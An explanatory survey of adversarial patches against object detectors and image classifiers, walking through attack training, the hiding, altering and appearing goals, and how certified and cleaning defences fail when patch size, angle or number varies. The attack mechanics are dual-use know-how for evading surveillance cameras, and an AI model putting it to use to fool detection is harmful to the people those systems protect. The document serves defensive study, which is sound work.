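# Patch-agnostic defences against adversarial patches that vary in scale, position and orientation

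## What an adversarial patch is and what a defence must find

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose content an attacker has optimised to make a computer vision model err. Outside the laboratory it is usually a sticker, a printed card or a panel on a shirt. The older kind of adversarial example changes every pixel of an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. A patch changes only a small part of the image, but by as much as the attacker likes, so the attacker needs access to the scene but not to the camera or its data. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a sticker for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence, and "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker lay beside the banana.

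Surveillance cameras and cars mostly rely on object detectors, which identify and locate each object. A defence that removes a patch before the detector runs must first find it, usually with no prior information about its size, position or orientation, or whether the image contains one.

### From image to boxes

A detector takes an image and outputs a list of detections, each with a box (its centre, width and height), a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes the two detector designs attacked in most patch research. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. The first slides a small window over a map of features computed from the image, places nine candidate boxes at each position (three sizes, each in three aspect ratios) and scores each box for whether it contains an object. In the second stage, another network classifies the highest-scoring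 candidates. YOLO works in a single pass. It divides the image into a grid and predicts several boxes, with scores, for each cell.

Both designs produce far more candidate boxes than there are objects; Liu and colleagues report about 20,000 for Faster R-CNN. A confidence threshold removes low-confidence boxes, then non-maximum suppression removes any box that overlaps too much with a higher-confidence one. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, set the confidence threshold at 0.3, while Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, give 0.5 to 0.7 as the usual range. Some newer detectors, such as DETR, do not use non-maximum suppression.

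The threshold is the weak point because an attacker only has to push the score below it, not to zero. Suppose the best box around a pedestrian scores 0.85, and a patch on the pedestrian's shirt lowers that to 0.25. The detector then omits the pedestrian under any of those settings, although everything outside the patch is as visible as before.

In a hiding attack, the patch makes the detector miss an object. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DisPatch*, give the example of a patch on clothing that keeps an airport camera from recognising a prohibited person. In an altering attack, the detector still draws a box around the object but gives it the wrong class. In an appearing attack, the patch raises the score of a candidate box where there is no object, as when a pattern on a billboard makes a surveillance system report a suspect vehicle. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks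 in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls these attacks object vanishing, miscategorisation and object fabrication, and *DisPatch* calls the appearing attack a creating attack. A single patch can also combine two of these attacks. Liu and colleagues trained one kind to make the detector report the patch itself as an object, such as a television, and ignore everything else in the picture.

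A defence that works against attacks with one goal may fail against attacks with another. Wang and colleagues point out that some existing defences protect against hiding attacks but fail against altering attacks.

### The patch equation

Most of the literature describes a patched image with some version of one equation. In the notation of Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, lightly shortened, it runs:

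X_adv = M ⊙ A(P, X, l, t) + (1 − M) ⊙ X

X is the clean image and X_adv the attacked one. P is the patch, which can have any shape. M is the mask, a map of the same width and height as the image with a 1 at every pixel inside the patch and a 0 everywhere else. The function A applies the patch to the image: it transforms P according to t, which covers scaling and rotation, and puts the result at position l. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. At any given pixel, then, one of the two terms vanishes. Where M is 1 the pixel comes from the transformed patch, and where M is 0 it comes from the original scene. (Wang and colleagues use the opposite convention, with 0 inside the patch, which is worth knowing before comparing formulas.)

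The defender has X_adv but none of the quantities on the right-hand side. The one to recover is M, because an accurate M lets the defender blank out the patch pixels and so remove everything the attacker controlled, without working out what P was or which model the attacker trained it on. The defender cannot recover the part of X under the patch. A physical patch replaces that part of the scene, so whatever a defence puts there is a guess. If the patch covers most of a person's torso, the detector has to find that person without seeing most of the torso, even when the mask is perfect.

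### Why a patch survives being moved, resized or turned

One might expect so finely tuned a pattern to stop working as soon as the camera shifts. It would, if the attacker had tuned it for a single view. Brown and colleagues tuned theirs for many, with a method called expectation over transformation. They looked for the patch that maximises

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(P, X, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the label the attacker wants and the average E runs over random images X, positions l and transformations t. In training, the attacker draws an image, a position, a size and an angle, pastes the patch in accordingly, runs the model and adjusts the patch's pixels to make ŷ more likely. Then the attacker draws again. A pattern that depends on one background or one exact alignment succeeds on few of the draws and adds little to the average. Over many rounds the optimisation favours patterns that push the model the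 same way under most of the conditions drawn.

Brown and colleagues also suggested why such patterns exist. A classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several objects, so it learns to detect the most salient one. An optimised patch can be far more salient than any real object. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, was much less effective than the patch.

A patch that must work on any image at any position needs far more area than a change made for one known image, where altering a single pixel of a 32-by-32 picture can be enough. The range of transformations used in training also limits the patch's robustness. Brown and colleagues concluded that their patch works regardless of scale or location, but the printable version in their appendix comes with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of vertical. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection* (2026)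 starts from two weaknesses of existing patches that depend on distance. Blur reduces their effect at long range, and at close range the camera may capture only part of the pattern.

Brown and colleagues predicted that a detector would see their toaster patch as just one more toaster, with no effect on the rest of the picture. Liu and colleagues confirmed this with Faster R-CNN, which still recognised every other object in the scene. A detector scores thousands of candidate regions separately, so one salient region cannot override the rest. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a patch, DPATCH, that attacks the box coordinates and the class labels together. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels in the top left corner of each image cut the mean average precision of a Faster R-CNN detector (an accuracy score, defined below) from 75.10% to 0.98%. They also trained a version that they moved to a new random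 position at every iteration, and they describe the attack's effect as independent of location. The formula for that training varies only the patch's position, so it is no reason to expect the attack to tolerate changes in size or angle as well.

Corner placement makes defence harder because the patch can suppress detection of objects it does not touch. Wang and colleagues assume in their threat model that the patch lies near the target or partly on it, which fits a printed shirt well enough but excludes DPATCH.

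### Measuring overlap and damage

Two measures of overlap recur throughout this literature. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share, divided by the area they cover together. Intersection over area (IoA) is the shared area divided by the area of just one of them. For example, suppose a patch is 40 by 40 pixels (1,600 in total) and a defence's mask covers 2,000 pixels, of which 1,200 fall on the patch. Together the two regions cover 1,600 + 2,000 − 1,200 = 2,400 pixels, so the IoU is 1,200/2,400 = 0.5. Dividing by the patch gives an IoA of 1,200/1,600 = 0.75, which is the share of the patch that the mask covers. Dividing by the mask gives 1,200/2,000 = 0.6, which is the share of the mask that lies on the patch. Because the two values measure different things, a paper that reports IoA has to specify the denominator.

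IoU between boxes is a poor measure for irregular patches, so *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) computes IoU on the masks themselves, in two ways. The first pools the pixels of all images before dividing, so large patches dominate the result and a defence that misses small patches can still score well. The second computes IoU for each image and then averages, which gives small and large patches the same weight.

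Average precision (AP) measures the quality of the detector's output. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AP averages the precision over a sweep of thresholds. A box counts as correct when its IoU with the true box passes a cutoff; "AP@0.5" means a cutoff of 0.5. Liu and colleagues define mean average precision (mAP) as the mean of AP over all classes, whereas Nguyen and colleagues define it as an average over several IoU cutoffs. mAP figures from different papers may therefore measure different things.

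Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attack works, and experimenters choose what counts as working. Wu and colleagues count the share of video frames in which the detector misses the target, misclassifies it or puts the box in the wrong place. A defence against a hiding attack can lower ASR by recovering hidden pedestrians and still hurt AP by adding many false boxes.

An accurate mask does not guarantee that detection recovers. Zheng and colleagues compared defences on mask accuracy and on how well they restored detection, and found that the defence that restored detection best had masks of only average accuracy. They recommend judging a defence by the AP of the attacked object, which seems right because the detector's purpose is to find objects.

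### Three ways to respond

The most direct defence is to retrain the detector on patched images, which is called adversarial training. *PBCAT* (2025) is a recent example. Retraining adds no delay when the detector runs, but Wu and colleagues object that the detector can overfit to the attacks in the training set. Jing and colleagues object that retraining is poorly suited to models already in use, since each new attack may require retraining again.

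A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within a stated set can change the result. The proof typically relies on covering parts of the image in turn, so that one version must be free of the patch. It applies only to patches in the stated set, which Zheng and colleagues note means that limits on patch size and number must be fixed in advance.

The remaining option is to clean the image first and leave the detector unchanged. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) classifies this as sample modification. Ma and colleagues distinguish it from the simpler policy of rejecting suspicious images, which raises an alarm but leaves the operator with no detections. Some proposals don't fit neatly into any of these categories. For example, Wu and colleagues' AdROD generates a new set of detectors from random noise for every frame,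 so an attacker has no fixed target to optimise against.

Cleaning usually proceeds in four stages:

1. **Score.** The defence gives every pixel or window a number for how patch-like it is. The result is a heat map.
2. **Mask.** A threshold turns the heat map into a yes-or-no map, and some tidying removes stray specks and closes holes.
3. **Fill.** The defence replaces the masked pixels, either with a plain colour such as black or by inpainting, which infers new content from the surroundings.
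4. **Detect.** The repaired image goes to the unchanged detector.

An early mistake affects every later step. If the threshold is too high, part of the patch stays in the picture. If it is too low, the defence erases real objects, even in images that contain no patch, and so causes the kind of failure the attacker wants. Ma and colleagues therefore changed the order. Their system regenerates the whole image first, compares it with the original and replaces only the pixels that differ most. Wu and colleagues list cases where localisation is generally difficult, including smooth patches with little fine detail, patches with irregular outlines and patches that overlap heavily with the target.

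### What "patch-agnostic" can mean

Many cleaning defences are described as patch-agnostic, meaning that they work without advance knowledge of the patch. This can mean several things, which the patch equation helps to distinguish. A defence may be agnostic about position (l), size or orientation (both in t), shape (the outline of M), number (how many separate regions M contains) or appearance (P), and each of these claims needs its own test.

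Researchers call a defence "patch-agnostic" when it does not need to know certain properties of the patch, but they differ on which properties. Jing and colleagues include appearance, shape, size, location and quantity. *ObjectSeeker*, a certified defence, applies the term to its masking and includes shape, size and location, though Ma and colleagues observe that it is limited to one patch per image. *Saliuitl* (2025) focuses mainly on the number of patches, because nothing restricts a real attacker to one, and claims that the amount of computation it needs does not grow with that number. Wang and colleagues also treat the attacker's goal as unknown.

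None of these lists includes orientation, perhaps because the authors assume that shape covers it, since a mask that can take any outline can also take a tilted one. But if the scoring stage relies on a network trained on upright patches, a tilted patch may never score high enough to reach the masking stage.

How much training a defence needs is a separate matter, though papers often conflate the two. Jing and colleagues' PAD needs no additional training, but it uses SAM, a pretrained model that outlines every region in an image without distinguishing patches from other regions. Ma and colleagues' system needs a generative model trained only on clean images, and they assume that the defender can get the detector's training data. Other defences train a network on images containing known patches, and Jing and colleagues argue that these fail on types of patch absent from the training set. Such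 a network can work regardless of a patch's position and still depend on its appearance. Defences without a patch-trained network can also require prior knowledge. For example, those that search for regions of high entropy (roughly, dense and unpredictable detail) need a cutoff, and Jing and colleagues point out that choosing it requires knowing how entropy is distributed in clean images and in patches.

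## Why a fixed patch size or position fails when the scene moves

A printed patch has a fixed physical size, but a defence works in pixels, and the number of pixels the patch covers changes whenever the camera or the target moves. When someone carries a patch down a corridor, its size in the image, and often its angle, changes in almost every frame, so a setting that suited one frame can be badly wrong a few seconds later.

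### What distance and angle do to a patch

In the simplest camera model, a flat object of width W that faces the camera at distance Z appears f × W / Z pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. The figures below are calculated from that formula, not measured in a test. They assume a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels and a square patch 28 cm wide, which is about right for the front of a shirt.

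| Distance | Width of patch (pixels) | Area (pixels) | Share of frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 280 | 78,400 | 8.5% |
| 3 m | 93 | 8,711 | 0.95% |
| 9 m | 31 | 968 | 0.11% |

A patch's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, and its area is inversely proportional to the square of that distance. When a person wearing the patch walks from 1 m to 9 m away, which takes about six seconds at an ordinary pace, its area in the image shrinks to 1/81 of what it was.

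Rotating the patch in the image plane, as when its wearer leans sideways, changes the size of the upright box that encloses it but not the area of the patch itself. A square of side s tilted by an angle θ needs a box of side s(cos θ + sin θ). At 45 degrees, the box is 1.41 times as wide as the patch and has twice its area, so half the box is background. Even at 20 degrees, the limit that Brown and colleagues advise for their printable sticker, the box has 1.64 times the area of the patch.

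Turning the patch away from the camera shrinks only one dimension. At 60 degrees its apparent width halves (cos 60° = 0.5), so the 93-pixel square at 3 m becomes a strip about 47 pixels wide and 93 high. At very close range, the edge of the frame may cut off part of the patch, and the remainder can have almost any outline. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection* raises this problem of incomplete capture.

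Distance and angle can weaken the attack as well as the defence. Attackers have responded with patches that change with the camera's viewpoint (Hoory, Shapira and colleagues, *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*) and patches sized for each image (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, 2026).

### Where the assumptions enter a defence

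Suppose a cleaning defence slides a square window over the image and averages a patch-likeness score inside it. The score is 3 on patch pixels and 1 everywhere else (invented values for easy arithmetic), and the window is 93 pixels wide, to fit the patch at 3 m. At that distance, a well-placed window averages 3. At 9 m, the patch fills only a ninth of the window, and the average drops to 1.22. At 1 m, the window again averages 3 but covers only a ninth of the patch, so a mask made from the single best window leaves most of the pattern in place. If the patch is at 3 m but tilted by 45 degrees, the best window averages 2.66 and misses about 17% of the patch.

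The threshold also depends on the window size. A threshold of 2 works at 1 m and 3 m but misses the patch at 9 m. Lowering it to 1.2 would catch the distant patch and also flag any brick wall or striped shirt that scores above 1.2. Using several window sizes together helps, but each additional size takes more time and makes harmless texture more likely to cross the threshold.

Taking the statistic over the whole image avoids choosing a window but dilutes the signal, because a small patch barely changes the average. The shift equals the patch's share of the frame multiplied by the difference between patch and background. With the scores above, the whole-frame average would be 1.17 at 1 m, 1.02 at 3 m and 1.002 at 9 m. Clean photographs differ from one another by far more than 0.002 on nearly any measure of texture, so no threshold could separate attacked frames from clean ones at 9 m. Within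 a window that fits, the same patch stands out by the full difference of 2. Wang and colleagues designed part of their defence, APEX, to counter this dilution.

A defence can introduce an assumption about patch shape when it turns scores into a mask. If it draws an upright square around whatever it finds, it must either cut off the corners of a tilted patch or delete an equal area of background. SAC, a defence that finds patches with a trained network, relies on an assumption about shape when it completes its masks. A defence can also assume there is only one patch. If it masks only the highest-scoring region, it leaves a second patch untouched.

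Position matters mostly in training. If every training image has its patch in the same place, a network can reduce its training error by responding to the place instead of the pattern. Early work on defending detectors covered a narrow range of positions. When Xiang and Mittal (2021) wrote *DetectorGuard*, they knew of only one earlier defence for detectors against patches, and it dealt with a patch in the corner of the image, made by an attacker who had not taken the defence into account.

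### PatchCleanser: masks sized for an assumed patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) is a certified defence for image classifiers that uses only masks, and it shows the role of a patch-size estimate in a certification proof.

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the defence has to try masks all over the image. Trying every position would take too long, since a 24 by 24 pixel mask has about 40,000 positions on a 224 by 224 image. Xiang and colleagues therefore move the mask in steps of s pixels, called the stride. A longer stride means fewer masks, but each mask must then be larger than the patch, or a patch lying between two neighbouring mask positions might not be fully covered by either.

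The required size follows from two neighbouring masks along one axis, one starting at pixel 0 and the next at pixel s. A patch of width p that starts at pixel s lies inside the later mask. The hardest case is a patch that starts one pixel earlier, at s − 1, because the mask at 0 must then contain it. That patch ends at pixel s + p − 2, and a mask of width m starting at 0 ends at m − 1. So the mask needs a width of at least

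m = p + s − 1

The defender estimates the patch width p and chooses k, the number of masks along each axis, to suit the available computing power. For an image n pixels wide, the stride is (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the stride is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. Six masks along each axis make 36 in total, each with four times the area of the patch.

Now at least one of the 36 masked images is free of the patch, but the defence can't tell which. A majority vote would be unsafe, because the attacker may still influence the other 35. A second round of masking solves this:

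1. The defence classifies all 36 masked images. If they agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each image whose label differs from the majority and applies all 36 masks again on top of the mask already there. If all 36 results agree with that image's own label, the defence returns the label. Otherwise it discards that image and tries the next dissenter.
3. If no dissenter passes, it returns the majority label.

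The guarantee holds for any image that the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks when no patch is present. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, some mask in the first round covers it, and that masked image gets the correct label. The masked images therefore can't all agree on a wrong label in step 1. A dissenter with a wrong label can't pass step 2, because one of its 36 additional masks covers the patch and restores the correct label, which breaks the agreement. The majority label in step 3 can't be wrong either. If it were, the image with the patch covered would be a dissenter with the correct label, and since adding a second mask would never change that label, it would already have passed step 2. The argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so the guarantee also covers attackers who know the defence in full.

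On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of test images against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels, placed anywhere in the image. The best earlier defence in their comparison certified 26.0%. Their defended classifier was 83.9% accurate on clean images, compared with 84.8% without the defence.

### What a wrong size estimate costs

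Underestimating the patch width by a single pixel invalidates PatchCleanser's proof. With the masks above, a patch 33 pixels wide that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 64. The mask starting at 0 ends at 63 and the next one starts at 33, so neither covers the whole patch. PatchCleanser may still return the correct label, since an exposed strip one pixel wide probably does little harm, but the correct label is no longer guaranteed.

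Ordinary movement produces much larger errors than that. Tilting the 32-pixel patch by 45 degrees makes its upright bounding box 46 pixels wide. Halving the distance to the camera makes the patch 64 pixels wide. A mask then covers it completely only if the patch lies exactly on one of the 36 mask positions, out of nearly 26,000 possible positions.

If the defender overestimates the patch size, the proof still holds but applies to fewer images. Planning for a 64-pixel patch with the same 36 masks means that each mask grows to 90 pixels, and a pair of them can hide almost a third of the image. More images then fail the test, which requires a correct label under every pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of ImageNet images with masks for a 64-pixel patch, and 20.5% with masks for a 112-pixel patch. Because the certificate depends only on the masks, a defender who plans for 64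 pixels gets the same 46.1% even if the real patch is half as wide. Accuracy on clean images drops only slightly, staying above 80% even with masks for the 112-pixel patch.

It is therefore sensible to plan for the largest patch the camera will meet, but this only works up to a point. A patch 32 pixels wide at 9 m would be 288 pixels wide at 1 m, wider than the whole image. No PatchCleanser setting covers that range. Other defences share this problem, because a patch that fills the image leaves nothing to classify.

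Planning for more shapes or more patches also lowers certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues found six mask shapes, from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5, that together cover any upright rectangle of up to 1% of the image. Using all six lowered certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images to 49.8%, from 68.2% for a square patch alone. The six shapes don't cover every tilted patch, because a square with 1% of the pixels, turned by 45 degrees, needs an upright box with 2%. For two patches, each mask becomes a pair of masks, and certification requires checking every group of four. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one square of 2%.

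PatchCleanser runs faster with fewer masks, but those masks are larger, which lowers the share of images it can certify. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds per image. A faster configuration took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images.

*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to work without an estimate of the patch's size. The defence, also for classifiers, breaks the network's internal activity into recurring visual patterns, or concepts, and ranks them by their influence on the output. It then blurs the pixels where the top two concepts are most active, assuming that a successful patch must be among those concepts. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with patches covering 1% to 3% of the image, it correctly labelled 94.4% to 96.0% of successfully attacked images, compared with 90.3% to 92.2% for PatchCleanser.

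The comparison favours the newer method because Mehrotra and colleagues reduced the number of PatchCleanser's masks from six to three. If that means three along each axis, the mask for a 32-pixel patch grows from 64 to 96 pixels per side and hides more than twice the area. They also tested their own method only against particular attacks, and not against an attacker who knew about the defence.

More importantly, the defence still depends on an assumption about patch size. It does not need the size as an input, but someone has to choose a share of pixels to blur that is large enough for the patch. With the largest patches, the defence recovered 95.9% of images at 5% per concept and 52.1% at 2%. At 2% it also did worse as the patch grew, as expected when the amount it can remove is limited. Results for 1% and 2% are almost identical, as are those for 3% and 4%, and so on up the scale. The likely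 reason is that the classifier's last layer of features is a 7 by 7 grid, with each cell covering about 2% of the image, so the defence can only add or drop whole cells. Mehrotra and colleagues tested no patch larger than 3% of the image.

### DetectorGuard: an alarm instead of a repair

A classifier gives one label for each of the 36 masked versions of an image, and those labels can agree, but there is no simple way to take a vote between a detector's lists of boxes. Xiang and Mittal avoided this problem by leaving the detector's boxes unchanged and checking only whether any are missing.

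DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector next to a cruder network that marks where the image seems to contain an object of any kind. The cruder network resists patches because each of its features depends on only a small area of the image, its receptive field. Along one axis, a patch p pixels wide can corrupt at most (p + r − 1)/s features, rounded up, where r is the receptive field's width and s is now the spacing between neighbouring fields. With illustrative values of r = 33 and s = 8, the patch from the corridor example could corrupt up to 8 features per axis at 9 m, 16 at 3 m and 39 at 1 m.

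A window slides over these features and classifies each position as some object or as background. Negative evidence counts as zero, so a hiding patch can at most remove the contribution of the features it touches. The defence adds up the results at each location and applies a threshold to obtain a map of likely objects. It then deletes everything inside the detector's boxes from the map. A large remaining cluster indicates an object the detector has not reported, so DetectorGuard raises an alarm. If the detector reports an object that is missing from the map, DetectorGuard accepts the detector's box, so the cruder network's misses do not affect the results on clean images.

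This arrangement needs a window size and a threshold to run, but it needs a patch size only for the proof. For each possible patch location, the proof zeroes every feature the patch could reach and checks whether enough of the object remains on the map to form a cluster. If enough remains at every location, no patch of that size can hide the object without triggering an alarm.

This leaves the operator without a box and lets an attacker who only wants to disrupt the system trigger alarms at will. DetectorGuard can also raise false alarms when there is no attack. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) reports them on 5.2% of clean images from VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes.

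### ObjectSeeker: cutting the image along lines

ObjectSeeker returns boxes instead of alarms, without needing a mask fitted to the patch. It divides the image with 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones. For each line, it blanks out each side in turn and runs an unmodified detector on the other, which makes 120 masked images. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masked images doesn't contain the patch. For instance, blanking out everything above a line at a person's waist removes a patch on the chest, and the detector may still recognise the legs.

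The 120 runs produce many duplicate boxes, which are hard to remove safely. ObjectSeeker also runs the detector on the unmasked image. It discards a box from a masked image if a box from the unmasked image covers more than 60% of it, then groups the remaining boxes by overlap and merges each group into one. An attacker who knows this could try to plant a large false box so that a good one is deleted. But the false box would have to cover most of the good box, and therefore part of the object. If the good box lies inside the object and covers half of it, the planted box must cover more than 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the object, so the output still includes the object, though with a less accurate box.

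Xiang and colleagues report the share of objects for which their procedure proves that one square patch covering 1% of the image's pixels can't hide the object. The figures here are for the YOLOR detector on the VOC dataset, at a setting where the defended detector finds 80% of objects in clean images.

| Defence and guarantee | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|
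| DetectorGuard, box or alarm | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, box | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| ObjectSeeker, box with correct class | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |

Only the last column matters for a patch printed on a shirt, and there the proof fails for about four objects in five. This is under a lenient criterion that counts a box as a success if it touches any part of the object. A failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists, so the defence could protect more objects than the proof covers.

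ObjectSeeker needs more computation to improve on DetectorGuard. If ObjectSeeker is limited to less than about 20 times the computation of the plain detector, DetectorGuard certifies more objects, and it uses only about twice as much computation as the detector alone. Xiang and colleagues brought ObjectSeeker to 25 frames per second with eight graphics processors and other optimisations.

### What ObjectSeeker needs to run and what its proof needs

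Running a defence and proving something about it are separate procedures with separate inputs. This is why Xiang and colleagues are partly right to use the term "patch-agnostic" and Zheng and colleagues are partly right that certified defences need limits on patch size and number, even though the two seem to contradict each other.

ObjectSeeker can run without knowing a patch's size, shape or position. It needs only the number of lines and a few thresholds, and all the single-patch tests used the same values. The proof does require the size, shape and position, because it checks the object against each patch in a defined set. Xiang and colleagues make this distinction themselves and note that patch-agnostic certification is impossible, because nobody can prove robustness to an attacker of unlimited power. They also assume a patch of "reasonable" size, meaning one that does not hide the entire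 object, but that only rules out cases where no detector could succeed.

The tests support the claim about size and shape. When the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, the certified share hardly changed for patches away from the object, though it fell for patches on it. Varying the patch's aspect ratio from 16:1 to 1:16 made almost no difference when the patch was off the object, and the certified share for patches on it varied only between 16.8% and 21.3%. The proof doesn't need to treat tilt separately, because a certificate for a rectangle also covers any shape that fits inside it. For example, a square covering 0.5% of the image and turned by 45 degrees fits inside an upright square covering 1%.

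When the number of patches varies, the objection applies to the defence as well as to its proof, because the defence relies on there being only one patch when it runs. With one patch on the chest and another on the shins, a line that removes both may remove nearly all of the person. Xiang and colleagues showed that pairs of masks can handle two patches, but 120 masks make 7,260 distinct pairs, each requiring another run of the detector. In a trial on 200 images with two patches of 0.5% each, the certified share was 51.7% for patches far from the object, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for patches on it.

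Distance also matters because the lines stay fixed while a person farther away appears smaller. In the 720-pixel frame used above, 30 horizontal lines lie 24 pixels apart. Suppose the patch ends one metre above the ground. At 9 m, the legs below it are 111 pixels long, and cutting the image at the nearest line under the patch removes at most 24 of those pixels. At 27 m, the legs are 37 pixels long, and the same cut may leave only 13. More lines would help, but each additional pair, one horizontal and one vertical, requires four more detector runs.

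ObjectSeeker also addresses only hiding attacks. Its output always includes the boxes detected in the unmasked image, so it keeps any false box that a patch creates there.

### Certificates for images that may already contain a patch

The certified shares for PatchCleanser and ObjectSeeker come from clean test images with known answers. They estimate how often the defence would hold, but an operator can't use them to check whether the label for a new image is safe. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) can certify the label of an incoming image, but still only for classifiers and for a square patch from a set fixed in advance.

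PatchCleanser's test can't be used directly here because it requires the true label. An alternative is to check whether every pair of masks gives the same answer as the unmasked image. If the clean original would have passed this check, a successfully attacked version always fails it, because the unmasked image gets the wrong label and a mask over the patch restores the correct one. The operator would therefore have no certificate in the cases where one is needed.

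MRCert uses more masks. If no pair of masks changes the predicted label, it treats the image as clean. Otherwise it searches for one mask after which no two further masks change the label, which suggests that this mask has removed the only patch, and returns the resulting label. It certifies that label only if no three further masks change it. The extra masks are needed because the certificate covers every image that differs from the received one by a single patch. That set includes the clean original, which is why the certified label must match the original's, but it also includes images with two patches, which the method must handle too. The certificate guarantees that the patch did not change the label, but not that the classifier was right.

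Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images and examined those that the undefended classifier then misclassified. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of them when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none, as expected from the argument above. A stricter measure counts the clean images for which every possible patched version would also receive a certificate. By that measure MRCert reached 38.7% at 16 pixels and 15.6% at 32. Certifying the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

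A patch that is 16 pixels wide grows to 32 pixels when the camera halves its distance, and to 48 pixels at a third of the distance. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE can't certify any image against two patches of 48 pixels or more. MRCert's stricter guarantee against one patch requires the same condition as PatchCURE's guarantee against two, so a defender who sizes the masks for 48 pixels because the camera may come that close would lose the stricter guarantee at every distance.

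## Locating patches by gradients, entropy and the model's own responses

A defence that locates the patch first needs a measurement that gives clearly different values on a patch and on ordinary scenery, but it does not need masks planned for every place the patch might be. Some of these defences measure only the pixels. Others use the attacked model's internal activity, or its output after the defender adds something to the image.

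### Local Gradients Smoothing

An optimised patch usually packs many abrupt changes of colour into a small area. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, used this to protect image classifiers. Their defence, LGS, has four steps:

1. At every pixel, it measures how steeply the image changes horizontally (gx) and vertically (gy) and combines the two as √(gx² + gy²). It then rescales the results so that the smallest value in the image is 0 and the largest is 1.
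2. It divides this gradient map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels.
3. If the values in a block average more than 0.1, it keeps them. Otherwise it sets them all to zero.
4. It multiplies each pixel of the image by 1 − λg, where g is the remaining gradient value at that pixel and λ is a damping factor. It caps λg at 1.

With λ = 2.3, the strongest setting in the paper, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black. LGS therefore darkens pixels and, despite its name, doesn't blend them with their neighbours. Flat areas inside the patch have almost no gradient, so they stay nearly unchanged.

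LGS needs no training and no knowledge of the patch's position, shape or number. Its damping map is graded rather than binary, and the damped region can take any shape that 15-pixel blocks can approximate. But its block size and threshold both make it depend on the patch's scale. In the corridor example from the previous section, the 28 cm patch no longer fills a block beyond about 19 m, so background pixels dilute the block's average gradient.

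Moving the camera closer causes a different problem, because enlarging a pattern spreads the same changes of colour over more pixels and the average gradient falls roughly in proportion. If the patch averages 0.24 at 3 m, it averages about 0.08 at 1 m, and LGS no longer suppresses it even though it is much larger in the image. The rescaling in step 1 also makes the threshold depend on the rest of the scene. If sunlight on a chrome bumper doubles the steepest gradient in the frame, all the other rescaled gradients halve.

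Naseer and colleagues tested patches 42, 52 and 60 pixels wide on images 299 pixels wide. Without a defence, the classifier's accuracy fell from 75.6% on clean images to 11.0%, 2.8% and 0.8%. With the defence at λ = 2.3, accuracy against the three patches was 70.9%, 69.8% and 69.4%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 71.1%. Weaker damping (λ = 1.5) reduced clean accuracy less but left only 55.7% accuracy against the largest patch, so the best damping factor also depends on patch size. The tests provide little evidence about patches that move, because the patches sat along the image border and were of a type called LaVAN, which Naseer and colleagues report stops working after even a small shift in position.

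Another attack optimised the patch with LGS in place. Some steps in LGS block the usual calculation of how to improve the patch, so the attack did that calculation as if LGS left the image unchanged. It succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% without a defence.

### Entropy and Jedi

Entropy measures how unpredictable a set of values is. For a window of an image, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in the window that have value i, and the sum runs over all values that occur. Take a greyscale window of 8 by 8 pixels. On a blank wall, all 64 pixels have the same value, so p = 1 and H = 0. If noise gives every pixel a different value, each value has p = 1/64, and H = 64 × (1/64) × 6 = 6 bits.

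This version of entropy, H, depends only on how often each pixel value occurs, not on where the pixels are. If half the pixels are black and half are white, H is 1 bit, whether they form two solid halves or a chessboard. A chessboard has low entropy and steep gradients, while a gentle ramp through 64 shades of grey has 6 bits of entropy and hardly any gradient. Window size also limits H. An 8 by 8 window can't exceed 6 bits, while a 50 by 50 window can come close to 8, so a threshold chosen for one does not suit the other.

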